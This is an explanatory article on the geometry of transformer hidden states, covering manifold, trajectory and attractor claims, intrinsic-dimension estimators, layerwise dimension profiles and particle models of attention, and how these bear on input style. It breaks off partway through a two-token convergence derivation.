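# Manifolds, trajectories and attractors in the hidden states of transformer language models, and how they change with input style

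## What do hidden state, manifold, trajectory and attractor mean in a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes the probability that each entry in a fixed vocabulary comes next. Almost all large language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each piece of the text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and then updates all the vectors in a series of stages called layers. A hidden state is the vector for one piece of text after a given layer.

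A list of 768 numbers can also be read as the coordinates of a point in a space with 768 dimensions. Hidden states therefore have distances between them, form clouds, and move. Researchers describe this with terms from geometry and the mathematics of moving systems. Some say that the points lie on a manifold (roughly, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it), that a text traces a trajectory across it, and that the trajectory moves toward attractors. These claims bear on whether a model ends up in the same internal state when someone phrases the same request as a poem, in dialect or in legal prose.

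"Manifold", "trajectory" and "attractor" have exact meanings in mathematics, but papers on language models often use them loosely. Two papers that both report "attractors" may have measured different things.

### One sentence through the layers

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) gives an example in which Fred takes a day off and gets out his fishing pole. The next sentence is "He drove to the bank."

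The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use often, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, according to the glossary in Farid (2026), *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*. The model then looks up each token's starting vector, called its embedding, in a table. At this point "bank" has the same vector whether it means the side of a river or a financial institution.

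Then the layers begin. Each one does two things. Attention lets a token collect information from the tokens before it, as a weighted average in which the more relevant tokens count for more. This is how "fishing pole" can affect the vector for "bank". (It only works backwards. The hidden state at "drove" is the same whatever comes after it.) Next, a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector on its own, without reference to the others. These feed-forward parts hold about two thirds of a model's parameters, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out. Neither operation replaces the vector. The layer adds both results to what was already there:

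new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + feed-forward update

The hidden state at any depth equals the original embedding plus every update so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) emphasizes that it is the only channel through which the parts of the network affect one another.

Mozer and colleagues cite an experiment by Lepori and colleagues on Gemma2-9B, an open Google model, which used a technique for turning a hidden state back into readable text. In the shallow layers, the vector for "bank" was a mixture of the river and financial senses. The river sense prevailed only in the deep layers. If the model is later asked whether Fred will find an ATM at this bank, the shallow layers that process the question have no access to the deep layers where the ambiguity was resolved, so the model can revert to the financial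 sense.

After the last layer, the model rescales the last token's hidden state and multiplies it by a large matrix to get one score per vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the model then picks a token. To continue writing, it adds that token to the end of the text and repeats the whole procedure.

A prompt of forty tokens has forty hidden states at every layer, but most studies represent each prompt as a single point. Mean pooling averages the forty states. Last-token pooling keeps only the last one, because it is the only state that can carry information from the whole prompt. The choice can decide the result. The average shifts with the share of punctuation and common short words, which tends to change with style. The last state depends heavily on the last token, so a prompt that ends in a question mark and one that ends in a noun may be far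 apart just because their final tokens differ.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to express a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. People can often label a direction, for example as "French text" or "apologetic tone", by reading the passages in which it is strongest.

### What a manifold claim asserts

A manifold is a surface, possibly curved, that looks flat close up. The ground under a walker is the usual example: a position on the globe takes three numbers in space, yet the walker has only two independent directions to choose from. That count is the intrinsic dimension. A coiled wire has an intrinsic dimension of one even though the coil as a whole extends in three directions, so a method that fits flat planes to data will overstate the dimension of anything curled up. (Estimators that look only at close neighbours try to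 get around this.)

For a language model, the claim is that the hidden states produced by real text lie on a thin, perhaps curved, sheet and leave most of the space empty. With a finite number of noisy points, this can only hold approximately, and whether it holds may depend on the scale at which one examines the points.

The claim that hidden states lie near a manifold describes only where they are. Similarly, an aerial photograph can show that cars are lined up along a road, but not whether a car pushed into the field would roll back. Testing whether hidden states return to the manifold requires pushing them off it and observing what happens.

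### Depth trajectories, token trajectories and text loops

A trajectory is defined over time, and time can mean several things in a transformer. Mozer and colleagues count three ordered dimensions: the layers, the steps of the input, and the rounds of generation. Questions about attractors depend on which operation is repeated and what it is applied to.

A depth trajectory follows one token, such as "bank", from its embedding to the last layer. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call this the vertical trajectory. Because attention mixes the tokens at every step, the full state is the set of all the tokens' hidden states at a given layer, and the path of "bank" is only one part of the full trajectory. If the hidden states are pooled across the prompt, the path summarizes the paths of all the tokens. Each layer computes one update with its own weights, so the update rule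 changes at every step. Mathematicians call such a system non-autonomous. The process stops after between 6 and about 100 steps, by Farid's count.

A token trajectory is the sequence of hidden states at one layer, say the tenth, as the model moves through the text: first at "He", then at "drove", then at "to". The same weights apply at every step, but the vector at "the" does not determine the vector at "bank", which also depends on the token "bank" itself and on all the earlier tokens. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) identifies the full state. At each layer, it consists of a key and a value for every earlier token, which are the vectors that attention uses. At each step, the layer takes in the new token's vector and these stored keys and values, and outputs an updated vector and a store that is one entry longer.

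To test how much this growth matters, Oren and colleagues dropped the least attended entries from the store in three families of open models with about 7 billion parameters. On full-length books, the models' prediction score stayed within 0.4 points of the full version with an eighth of the store. To write stories and find facts in long documents, the models needed about half the store. A state of fixed size is therefore a fair approximation only for some tasks.

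In a text loop, a model repeatedly rewrites a whole text, for example by paraphrasing a paragraph and then paraphrasing each result. The state is the text, and the update is one complete run of the model under a fixed instruction. The update is the same each round, except for randomness in how the model samples its words. Of the three processes, this one comes closest to the kind of system for which mathematicians define attractors.

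Ordinary text generation falls between the token trajectory and the text loop. The model's output is fed back in one token at a time, but the earlier text stays in the context. Farid treats the entire context as the state and concludes that the process never returns to an earlier state, because the context keeps growing. When a model repeats a phrase endlessly, the repetition is only in the most recent tokens.

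### Fixed points, cycles, basins and contraction

Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define an attractor as the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. ("Smallest" is there so that nobody can declare the entire space an attractor and go home.)

A simple example is the update x → 0.5x + 2, which halves a number and adds 2. Repeating it from a start of 0 gives 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75, and from a start of 8 gives 6, 5, 4.5, 4.25. Both sequences approach 4. The update leaves 4 unchanged, which makes it a fixed point, and 4 is also an attractor because other starting values lead towards it. Its basin of attraction, the set of starting values that lead to it, includes every real number.

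The distance between the two runs shrinks from 8 to 4, 2, 1 and then 0.5. A map that brings every pair of points closer together by at least a fixed factor is called a contraction. In 1922 Stefan Banach proved that repeating a contraction from any starting point leads to the same fixed point, a result that covers ordinary spaces of vectors. Researchers who want to prove convergence therefore often look for a contraction.

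This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, suppose we repeatedly take the square root of a number's size and keep its sign. Then 16 goes to 4, 2, 1.41 and on towards 1, while −16 goes towards −1. The attractors are 1 and −1, and their basins are the positive and negative numbers respectively. Zero is also a fixed point, but nearby numbers move away from it, so 0.01 goes to 0.1 and then to about 0.32. Attractors can therefore pull points in the same basin together and drive apart points on either side of a border between basins. The starting points 0.01 and −0.01 are only 0.02 apart, but they end up 2 apart.

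An attractor can also be a cycle. Repeatedly applying the map x → 3.2x(1 − x) to nearly any starting value between 0 and 1 produces values that settle into alternating between roughly 0.51 and 0.80.

These examples all apply the same rule at every step, whereas a transformer's layers apply different rules. A toy stack of three layers could apply 0.5x + 2, then 3x, then 0.5x − 1.

| | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
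|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Run B | 8 | 6 | 18 | 8 |
| Distance | 8 | 4 | 12 | 6 |

The runs move closer together in the first layer and farther apart in the second, so measuring only one layer would be misleading. They start 8 apart and end 6 apart, at 2 and 8. No layers follow, so the word "eventually" in the definition of an attractor doesn't apply. A finite stack of different layers therefore has no attractor in the textbook sense, no matter how closely its states cluster along the way.

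Repeating the same stack many times would bring every starting value towards 8, because the three layers together compute x → 0.75x + 2, which is a contraction. A standard transformer goes through its stack only once per token, though looped transformers do reuse a block. For standard transformers, Farid advises replacing long-run notions with finite-time ones, such as how far apart two initially nearby states are by the last layer.

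Khona and Fiete face a related difficulty with brains, because the definition of an attractor assumes no changing outside input, and no piece of brain tissue meets that condition. They settle for periods when the input is roughly constant and look for several signs together: the states should gather on a subset with fewer dimensions, return to it after a disturbance, and stay there for a long time when nothing drives them.

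Checking whether a language model's hidden states gather in a region requires only a set of recorded states. Testing whether they return after a disturbance requires an intervention, and testing long-term stability requires a process that can keep running. Much of the literature reports only gathering, and "attractor-like region" is a fair name for what those studies have found.

### Where the vocabulary came from

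The idea that memories are attractors is much older than transformers. In 1982 John Hopfield described networks of simple units in which each stored pattern is an attractor, so a damaged version of the pattern returns to the complete one. Later models had continuous families of stable states, such as a ring, which can represent the direction an animal is facing. Such a family is called an attractor manifold, and it is the one case where both terms properly apply. Khona and Fiete consider the existence of attractors in the brain settled. They attribute these attractors to strong positive feedback among units that repeatedly excite one another, but a single pass through a transformer's layers contains no such feedback.

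Researchers first applied the idea to language in recurrent networks, the main design for text before transformers. A recurrent network processes a text word by word, using the same rule each time to update a single fixed-size vector, its hidden state. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained four kinds of recurrent network to tell positive reviews from negative ones, on three datasets. In the network they describe most fully, trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the hidden states over 1,000 test reviews, while the hidden states of untrained networks varied along many more directions.

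They then switched the input off. From random starting states, the vector almost stopped changing within a few steps. A numerical search found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a line in the direction the network used to classify reviews. "Amazing" pushed the state one way along the line, "horrible" pushed it the other way, and neutral words left it more or less in place, so the position on the line was a running score. The score faded over roughly 1,000 tokens, while the average review was about 175 words long, so the network could carry evidence from the first sentence to the last. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) recounts that with more than two categories, the line becomes a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, with one dimension fewer than there are categories.

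This is about as good as evidence for an attractor in a language network gets. It was possible because the state had a fixed size, the network applied the same rule at every step, and the experimenters could set the input to zero and watch how the state changed. A standard transformer also has a state of fixed size across its layers and receives no new input between them, but each layer applies a different rule and the computation ends after relatively few layers. The transformer does apply the same rule at each step along the text, but every step adds another token to the state.

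*Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2019) compares the addition inside each layer to the way a computer traces the path of a moving body. The computer repeatedly works out the body's velocity and adds a short straight step to its old position, much as each layer adds a small update to the hidden state. In this interpretation, the tokens are particles and depth is time. The feed-forward network moves each particle independently, and attention adds the influence of the other particles. Lu and colleagues borrowed a more accurate way to alternate two such influences from numerical analysis, putting attention between two half-strength feed-forward steps. The resulting network beat ordinary transformers with the same number of parameters on the tasks they tried.

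That result makes the analogy useful to designers, but it is weaker support for the idea that a trained transformer follows a smooth flow. Farid notes that whether a residual network approaches a differential equation as it gets deeper depends on how it is initialised and how its updates are scaled. Even if it does, the velocity in the equation changes from layer to layer, so theorems about long-run behaviour under a constant rule still do not apply.

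### Style, register and content

In linguistics, style traditionally means the language habits of a person or group, and register means the variety of language used in a situation, such as a personal letter or an academic article (Yang and Carpuat, 2025, *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*). Research on language models uses "style" more broadly for how something is said, as distinct from what is said (the content). This includes genre, register, dialect, figurative language and tone.

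The line between style and content is blurry. Yang and Carpuat reasonably complain that computing researchers have treated even positive versus negative sentiment as style, when it is arguably part of the content. On the account of register they follow, linguistic features occur in a register because they suit its situation and purpose. A letter, for example, uses "you" often because it has an addressee. Style and content are therefore linked in natural text, and collecting more data will not remove the link.

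Suppose a researcher records hidden states for a hundred sonnets and a hundred commercial leases and finds that they form two well-separated clusters. The texts differ in genre, topic, vocabulary, length and punctuation, and any of these might explain the gap.

Researchers can partly separate style from content. One of Yang and Carpuat's test sets uses posts by different authors from a single Reddit forum, which keeps the subject roughly constant. They also check how many words a rewritten text shares with the example it was meant to imitate, because a system can score well on style by copying the example's content. The cleanest comparison of hidden states uses pairs of texts that express the same message in different words.

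Even in a good pair, the two sentences use different words, so their tokens and embeddings differ and their depth trajectories start at different points, before the first layer. It also isn't always clear that both sentences carry the same message. "Shut the window" and "Could you possibly close the window?" make the same request, but the second also conveys something about the speaker's relation to the hearer, and it would be correct for a model's hidden states to reflect that difference. Any measured distance between the two also needs to be compared with the distance between two equally polite sentences about different subjects, in the same layer and with the same pooling.

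## Do hidden states lie on a low-dimensional manifold?

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers could in principle vary in 4,096 independent ways. For real text, estimates of the intrinsic dimension tend to be in the tens. This is good evidence that hidden states occupy only a small part of the available space, but much weaker evidence that they lie on a smooth surface. The estimates also depend on which hidden states researchers include and how closely spaced they are.

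### Estimating dimension from distances between neighbours

The most common estimators of dimension rely on how fast volume grows with distance. The volume within a distance r of a point grows in proportion to r on a line, r² on a flat sheet, and r^d on a d-dimensional surface. When d is large, nearly all of that volume is close to the outer edge, so a point's nearest neighbour is hardly any nearer than its second nearest.

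TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues published in 2017, turns this into a number. For each point, measure the distance r₁ to the nearest neighbour and r₂ to the second nearest, and take the ratio μ = r₂/r₁. If the points are spread evenly at this small scale, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within some smaller radius r is the ratio of the two volumes, (r/r₂)^d. Now μ exceeds a value m exactly when r₁ is smaller than r₂/m, and the chance of that is m^(−d). It follows that ln μ has an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. Averaging ln μ over all N points and inverting the average gives

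d = N / Σ ln μ

which is also the maximum-likelihood estimate that Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, uses. Suppose five points have ln μ values of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.25. They add up to 0.5, the mean is 0.1, and the estimate is 10. A mean of 0.1 corresponds to a second neighbour about 10% farther away than the first. In 100 dimensions the gap would be about 1%, so a little noise could change the answer a lot.

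The maximum-likelihood estimator of Levina and Bickel (2004) can use more neighbours than TwoNN. For each point, it averages ln(T_k/T_i) over the k − 1 nearest neighbours, where T_i is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour. The estimate is the reciprocal of this average. With k = 4 and distances of 8.6, 9.1, 9.6 and 10, the logarithms average 0.095 and the estimate is 10.5. With k = 2, the formula is the same as TwoNN's. Using more neighbours makes the estimate steadier but requires the points to be evenly spread over a larger region.

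GRIDE, a later extension of TwoNN, compares the distance to neighbour number k with the distance to neighbour number k/2. There is no simple formula for general k, so GRIDE searches numerically for the dimension d that makes the observed distance ratios most probable. Raising k estimates the dimension at a larger scale. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, look for a range of k over which the estimate stays roughly constant, because the estimate reflects noise at very small scales and is distorted by the surface's curvature at very large ones.

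Persistent homology tracks the shape of the whole cloud as the scale changes, for example by growing a ball around every point and recording when separate clusters merge. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) credits Schweinhart (2021) with connecting persistent homology to box dimension. A set has box dimension d if halving the width of the boxes multiplies the number needed to cover it by 2^d. The simplest version of the estimator joins all N points into a single network of the least total length. That length grows roughly as N^(1 − 1/d), so quadrupling the number of points doubles the length on a flat sheet and multiplies it by about 3.5 in ten dimensions.

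Principal component analysis instead finds the perpendicular straight directions along which a cloud of points varies most, and researchers count how many they need to cover, say, 90% of the variation. As with the coiled wire, curvature inflates this count, so it is usually the larger of the two estimates. But it can be smaller. A ribbon one metre long and one millimetre wide has almost all its variation in one direction, so the linear count is one, but the ribbon is two-dimensional at scales smaller than its width.

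### One point per text, or one point per token

Researchers apply these estimators to two kinds of point cloud and call both "the manifold". In the first, each text contributes one point, usually its last token's hidden state, and the dimension describes how many independent ways the texts can differ. In the second, the points are the hidden states of tokens from a single text, and the dimension describes how varied those states are. *Memorization in Language Models* uses the second kind to give each text its own dimension, so a poem can be compared with a news report.

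Neither number determines the other. A thousand near-copies of one wide-ranging essay form a tight cloud across texts, even though the tokens inside each copy are spread out. A thousand texts that each repeat a different word could be spread far apart, with the tokens inside each text close together.

The choice of which tokens to compare can change the result. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the last-token states of different prompts. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It stayed roughly level through the layers, at about 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and about 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B. Viswanathan and colleagues had reported that it rises through the layers of a Llama model, but they had compared tokens within a single prompt.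 Those tokens share much of their context and influence one another, so their states can become more alike even when those of separate prompts do not.

Some studies mix the two. Mabrok pools the hidden states of every token in a set of randomly chosen Wikipedia passages, about 1,800 points per layer, so the resulting dimension reflects differences both within and between passages.

### The rise and fall across layers

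Valeriani and colleagues had studied how dimension changes with depth in only one language model before Cheng and colleagues gave the first full account. Cheng and colleagues used five open models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters (OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral), all with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three collections of text and split them into batches of 10,000. They then applied GRIDE to the last token's hidden states at each layer to estimate their dimension.

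The estimates were on the order of 10, hundreds of times smaller than 4,096. In most of the models, they rose from about layer 6 or 7, peaked, and fell by about layer 20. OPT peaked later, between layers 17 and 23. All five models also had a second, generally lower peak near the end.

In the most informative control, Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each collection before cutting it into sequences, which destroys grammar and meaning but keeps the word frequencies. The dimension then stayed low at every layer. An untrained Pythia also had no peak, but one appeared during training. So the peak depends on a trained model processing coherent text.

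Cheng and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the hidden states to test what information was available at each depth. Around the peak, the classifiers became worse at recovering input length but reached or approached their highest accuracy at judging whether a sentence is grammatical or semantically coherent. An earlier peak also correlated with better next-word prediction, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across 15 combinations of model and text collection. They interpret the peak as the point where the model completes its first full linguistic analysis, but the evidence is correlational and they leave causal tests to future work.

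Valeriani and colleagues had instead associated meaning with the layers after the peak, where dimension falls. They averaged the hidden states across the tokens of each sequence, which Cheng and colleagues suggest may partly explain the disagreement.

Mabrok found a similar rise and fall in six smaller models.

| Model | Numbers per hidden state | Layers | Peak, TwoNN | Peak, maximum likelihood | Last layer, maximum likelihood |
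|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 12 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 12 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 12 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 48 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 24 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 16 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

Mabrok calls this an "hourglass" profile, although an hourglass is narrowest in the middle. The TwoNN peaks are close together even though the longest hidden states have more than two and a half times as many numbers as the shortest. Mabrok interprets this as a property shared across architectures, but it may partly result from the sampling, since every cloud had roughly the same number of points and came from the same source.

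### What else moves the estimate

Sample size is a serious problem in 20 dimensions. The number of points within a given radius grows with the 20th power of that radius, so halving the distance to every nearest neighbour would take about a million (2²⁰) times as many points. Mabrok's point clouds would need nearly two billion hidden states per layer. The neighbours in these studies are therefore not very near, and the assumption that points are evenly spread between them is doubtful. Neighbour-based estimators also tend to underestimate the dimension, and Schulte and Rügamer show that this error grows drastically as the true dimension rises.

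The measured dimension also depends on which words are sampled. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B, using the hidden state at the final word of 10,000 passages for each class. Nouns had a clearly higher dimension in nearly every layer, but the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample about 43. When Osman and colleagues limited both samples to 25 words, with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

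To see why, suppose GRIDE uses 128 neighbours. If each noun ends 400 passages, all 128 neighbours can be the same noun in other contexts, and the estimate measures how much context changes that noun's hidden state. Osman and colleagues call this the local regime. In the global regime, each noun ends only a few passages. With four passages per noun, for example, at least 125 neighbours must be other nouns, so the estimate measures how nouns differ from one another.

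The switch begins when the number of passages per word equals the number of neighbours. With N passages, n different words and k neighbours, this happens at n = N/k, or about 78 words for 10,000 passages and 128 neighbours. As the number of words increased, the dimension fell in the local regime and rose to a ceiling in the global regime.

The formula predicted the switch at every scale that Osman and colleagues tried, from 16 to 512 neighbours, and in seven other models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The formula assumes that a word's hidden states cluster together. This assumption held almost perfectly in early and middle layers. In the last layers of the most varied samples, however, only 20% to 40% of the expected neighbours were the same word.

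The peak in the middle layers appeared in both regimes, which supports Cheng and colleagues' main result. Their shuffled-text control also still holds, because shuffling keeps word frequencies and so should leave the number of different final tokens about the same. Late peaks are less reliable, since Osman and colleagues found a sharp second peak exactly at the switch and consider it an artefact. Anyone comparing the dimension of poems with that of contracts would need to check that the two samples end in a similar variety of words.

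Schulte and Rügamer raise a more basic objection, that the true dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next. Their proof relies on each layer stretching distances by at most a fixed factor, which holds for attention as long as its inputs stay within a bounded region. Such a map can fold or flatten a sheet, but it cannot spread a line out into an area. Yet with 10,000 Wikipedia prompts, the estimated dimension rose through the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They conclude that these estimators do not track the true dimension, even as a consistent underestimate.

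They traced the rise to how distances change in the early layers. Near and far neighbours move away by similar amounts, which pushes the ratios of their distances towards 1. If the first and second neighbours are at distances of 10 and 12 and both move 10 farther away, the ratio drops from 1.2 to 1.1 and the TwoNN estimate roughly doubles. The estimates also rose and fell with an entropy measure of how evenly the variation is spread over straight directions, and Schulte and Rügamer propose that the profile reflects this spread.

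The theorem and the measurements are compatible, because the exact definition of dimension refers to ever smaller neighbourhoods, which no finite sample can reach. If the metre-long ribbon is a millimetre wide, points scattered on it about a centimetre apart will look one-dimensional. If a layer stretches the ribbon's width to ten centimetres, the same points will look two-dimensional. The ribbon had two dimensions all along, but the layer changed the cloud's shape at the scale of the sample. So the rise and fall in measured dimension is real and repeatable, but a reported dimension of 20 describes a cloud at one spacing of points and is not a fixed property of the model.

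### Curved manifolds for single concepts

Claims about a single concept are easier to check than claims about all hidden states, because the researcher knows what shape to expect, such as a line for years or a circle for colours. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) tests whether a model's representations have such shapes.

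They also took hidden states from layer 7 of GPT-2 small at tokens for the years 1900 to 1999. Each hidden state contains much that is unrelated to the year, so they used a sparse autoencoder to extract the relevant part, as Engels and colleagues had done earlier. They then scaled each vector to length 1. In a three-dimensional plot, the points formed a single bending curve.

To check the order, Modell and colleagues linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and measured the distance from 1900 along these links. This approximates the distance along the curve rather than straight across its bends. The order matched the calendar almost perfectly, with a rank correlation above 0.99.

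Distance along the curve was not proportional to the number of years between two points, because recent years were farther apart. Modell and colleagues then tried a scale based on the logarithm of 2019 minus the year, using 2019 because GPT-2 was released that year. Distances on this scale had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve. The step from 1989 to 1999 is more than four times as long on this scale as the step from 1900 to 1910. They chose the logarithmic scale after a linear one had failed, so the good fit needs confirmation on other data.

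Modell and colleagues argue that a timeline curves through several dimensions, even though a straight line could hold it, because the next layer reads a hidden state largely through weighted sums of its entries. If the timeline were straight, such a sum could recover the year but not, for example, its square, which would help pick out the middle of the century. If the timeline also bends into a direction that varies with the square, a weighted sum can recover that too. Each further power of the year needs another direction. This would explain why a one-dimensional concept can have a much higher linear count.

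The shape that best fits the hidden states can depend on the question in the prompt. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026) scores how well candidate shapes fit the same hidden states. Each shape, such as a circle, implies certain distances between points. The method finds the linear projection that best reproduces these distances, then measures the error on held-out examples. In three open models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, a circle fitted calendar dates best when the prompt asked who had done something first, and separate clusters fitted best when it asked who was born in a given season. The scores of different shapes are often close, so the paper adds statistical tests. Adding noise to the directions that contained the shape made the models' answers worse, while equal noise in random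 directions had almost no effect.

That kind of intervention is stronger evidence than a plot, because a shape in the data may not affect the model's output. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) used one to test whether the curvature matters. Llama-3.2-1B was given long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one roughly matched that curve. The hidden states for bell curves with averages from 300 to 700, all with a spread of 100, lay along a curved line.

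Sarfati and colleagues then tried to shift the average of the model's prediction from 300 to 500. Moving the last layer's hidden state halfway along the straight line towards the states for 700 centred the prediction on 500 but made it far too spread out. Moving it along the bent line kept the spread much closer to 100. The straight route cuts across the bend and passes through states that represent a different, more uncertain belief.

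These results concern one concept at a time, often after researchers have isolated it from the rest of the hidden state. They are good evidence that models contain curved structures, but they do not imply that complete hidden states, which combine thousands of concepts, form one smooth surface.

### Low-dimensional is weaker than smooth

A low dimension estimate cannot establish that points lie on a smooth surface. For example, points scattered along two crossing lines would give a TwoNN estimate of about 1, but the X they form is not a manifold, because the area around the crossing does not look like a single line however closely one zooms in. A cloud of points can also consist of several sheets with different dimensions, and a single estimate then blends those dimensions together.

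The claim that hidden states lie on a smooth manifold is informative only with a stated scale and a limit on how sharply the manifold may bend. Without a limit on bending, a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points, and the set of hidden states is finite because a fixed vocabulary allows only finitely many texts up to a given length. Schulte and Rügamer point out that the exact dimension of this set is zero, as it is for any set of isolated points.

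In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether token embeddings lie on a manifold. For each token in the vocabulary, they counted how many other token embeddings lie within a radius r, and plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. The slope is the local dimension. On a manifold without sharp bends, the slope should stay constant over the range they examined, so a statistically significant change is evidence against a manifold at that token. They also tested for a looser structure similar to a rope, which looks three-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from afar. In such a structure, the slope can fall but not rise as the radius grows.

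All four models failed the manifold test, at 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, 54 of Pythia-6.9B's 50,254, 33 of Llemma-7B's 32,016, and 40 of Mistral-7B's 32,016. Many of these tokens were word fragments or could only begin a word. Every model except Pythia also failed the test for the looser structure at a few tokens.

Only about one token in a thousand failed the test, but a single true failure would be enough to rule out a manifold, just as the single crossing in an X means that the X is not one. Passing the test is not evidence for a manifold. A connected manifold also has the same dimension everywhere, whereas in GPT-2 the local dimension at small radii was 20 or less for a quarter of the tokens and 531 or more for another quarter. The test's main weakness is its limit on bending, which Robinson and colleagues set by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. They acknowledge that a more sharply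 curved manifold could still fit.

Their data are the embeddings, before any processing by the first layer. Mabrok argues that a smooth manifold emerges from layer 1 onwards, because TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator agree there and small neighbourhoods are almost flat. Neither observation is strong evidence of a manifold. Both estimators would also agree on the X, and a small neighbourhood can look flat even in a cloud with no smooth structure, since any 20 points lie exactly in some flat 19-dimensional space.

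Robinson and colleagues prove that almost all transformers carry the irregularities through to the output, under certain conditions on the embeddings' dimension, the context length and the number of output tokens collected. Mistral and Pythia meet these conditions with either of two dimension estimates, while GPT-2 and Llemma meet them only with the lower one. Robinson and colleagues also predict that prompts with irregular tokens will get less stable responses, but they did not test this on actual responses. Their method works on any cloud of points, so researchers could apply it directly to hidden states from the middle layers, where the evidence for a smooth manifold is still indirect.

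## Can a transformer have attractors in the strict sense?

An ordinary transformer can't, because it has a finite number of layers and each applies a different rule. Two lines of research avoid these obstacles. Mathematicians study an idealised transformer with endless layers that all share the same weights, and prove where its tokens go. Engineers build looped transformers, which apply one block of layers repeatedly, and researchers have found that the hidden states settle in several of these models. But both lines of research follow one prompt at a time, so neither shows that two phrasings of a request reach the same state.

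### Tokens as particles on a sphere

*A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) treats tokens as particles and depth as time, as Lu and colleagues had done. Real transformers rescale hidden states to control their lengths. The paper's model simplifies this by fixing every vector's length at 1, so each token is a point on a sphere and only its direction can change.

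At every moment, token i gives each token j (itself included) the attention weight

e^(β xᵢ·xⱼ) / Σₖ e^(β xᵢ·xₖ)

Here xᵢ·xⱼ is the inner product of the two vectors, which equals the cosine of the angle between them when both have length 1. The number β sets how selective attention is. At β = 0 all tokens count equally, and at large β a token attends almost entirely to itself and its closest neighbours. Each token turns towards the average of all the tokens, weighted by attention.

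In a real layer, learned query and key matrices transform the vectors before this comparison, and a value matrix transforms them before averaging. In the central theorem, all three are the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The theorem's model also omits the feed-forward networks, has a single attention head where real layers run many in parallel, and lets tokens attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

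Under these assumptions, if there are two or more tokens in three or more dimensions, all the tokens converge to a single point as time goes to infinity. This holds for any β of 0 or more and from almost every starting arrangement. The exceptions, such as two tokens at exactly opposite ends of the sphere, have probability zero. Geshkovski and colleagues credit this general result to earlier work, and add that convergence is exponentially fast for randomly placed tokens when there are at least as many dimensions as tokens.

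The proof is easiest to follow when all the tokens start in the same half of the sphere. Let u be the centre of that half. The token farthest from u turns towards the others, which are all at least as close to u, so it cannot move farther out. The edge of the group can therefore only move inward, and it does so until the tokens coincide. A random arrangement practically always falls within one half when there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. This argument needs only positive attention weights, so it works for any query and key matrices.

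The value matrix matters much more. If it is minus the identity, the tokens repel one another and spread out. Whether tokens cluster for general matrices is an open question, although Geshkovski and colleagues saw similar clustering in simulations of 32 tokens in 128 dimensions with random matrices.

### How long two tokens take to meet

Suppose there are only two tokens, at an angle θ. The first gives the second a weight of

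w = e^(β cos θ) / (e^β + e^(β cos θ))

and gives itself the rest. A token cannot turn towards itself, so only the other token's pull counts. The sideways part of that pull has length sin θ, so the first token turns at a rate of w sin θ. The second token turns towards the first at the same rate, and the angle between them shrinks at a rate of 2w sin θ.

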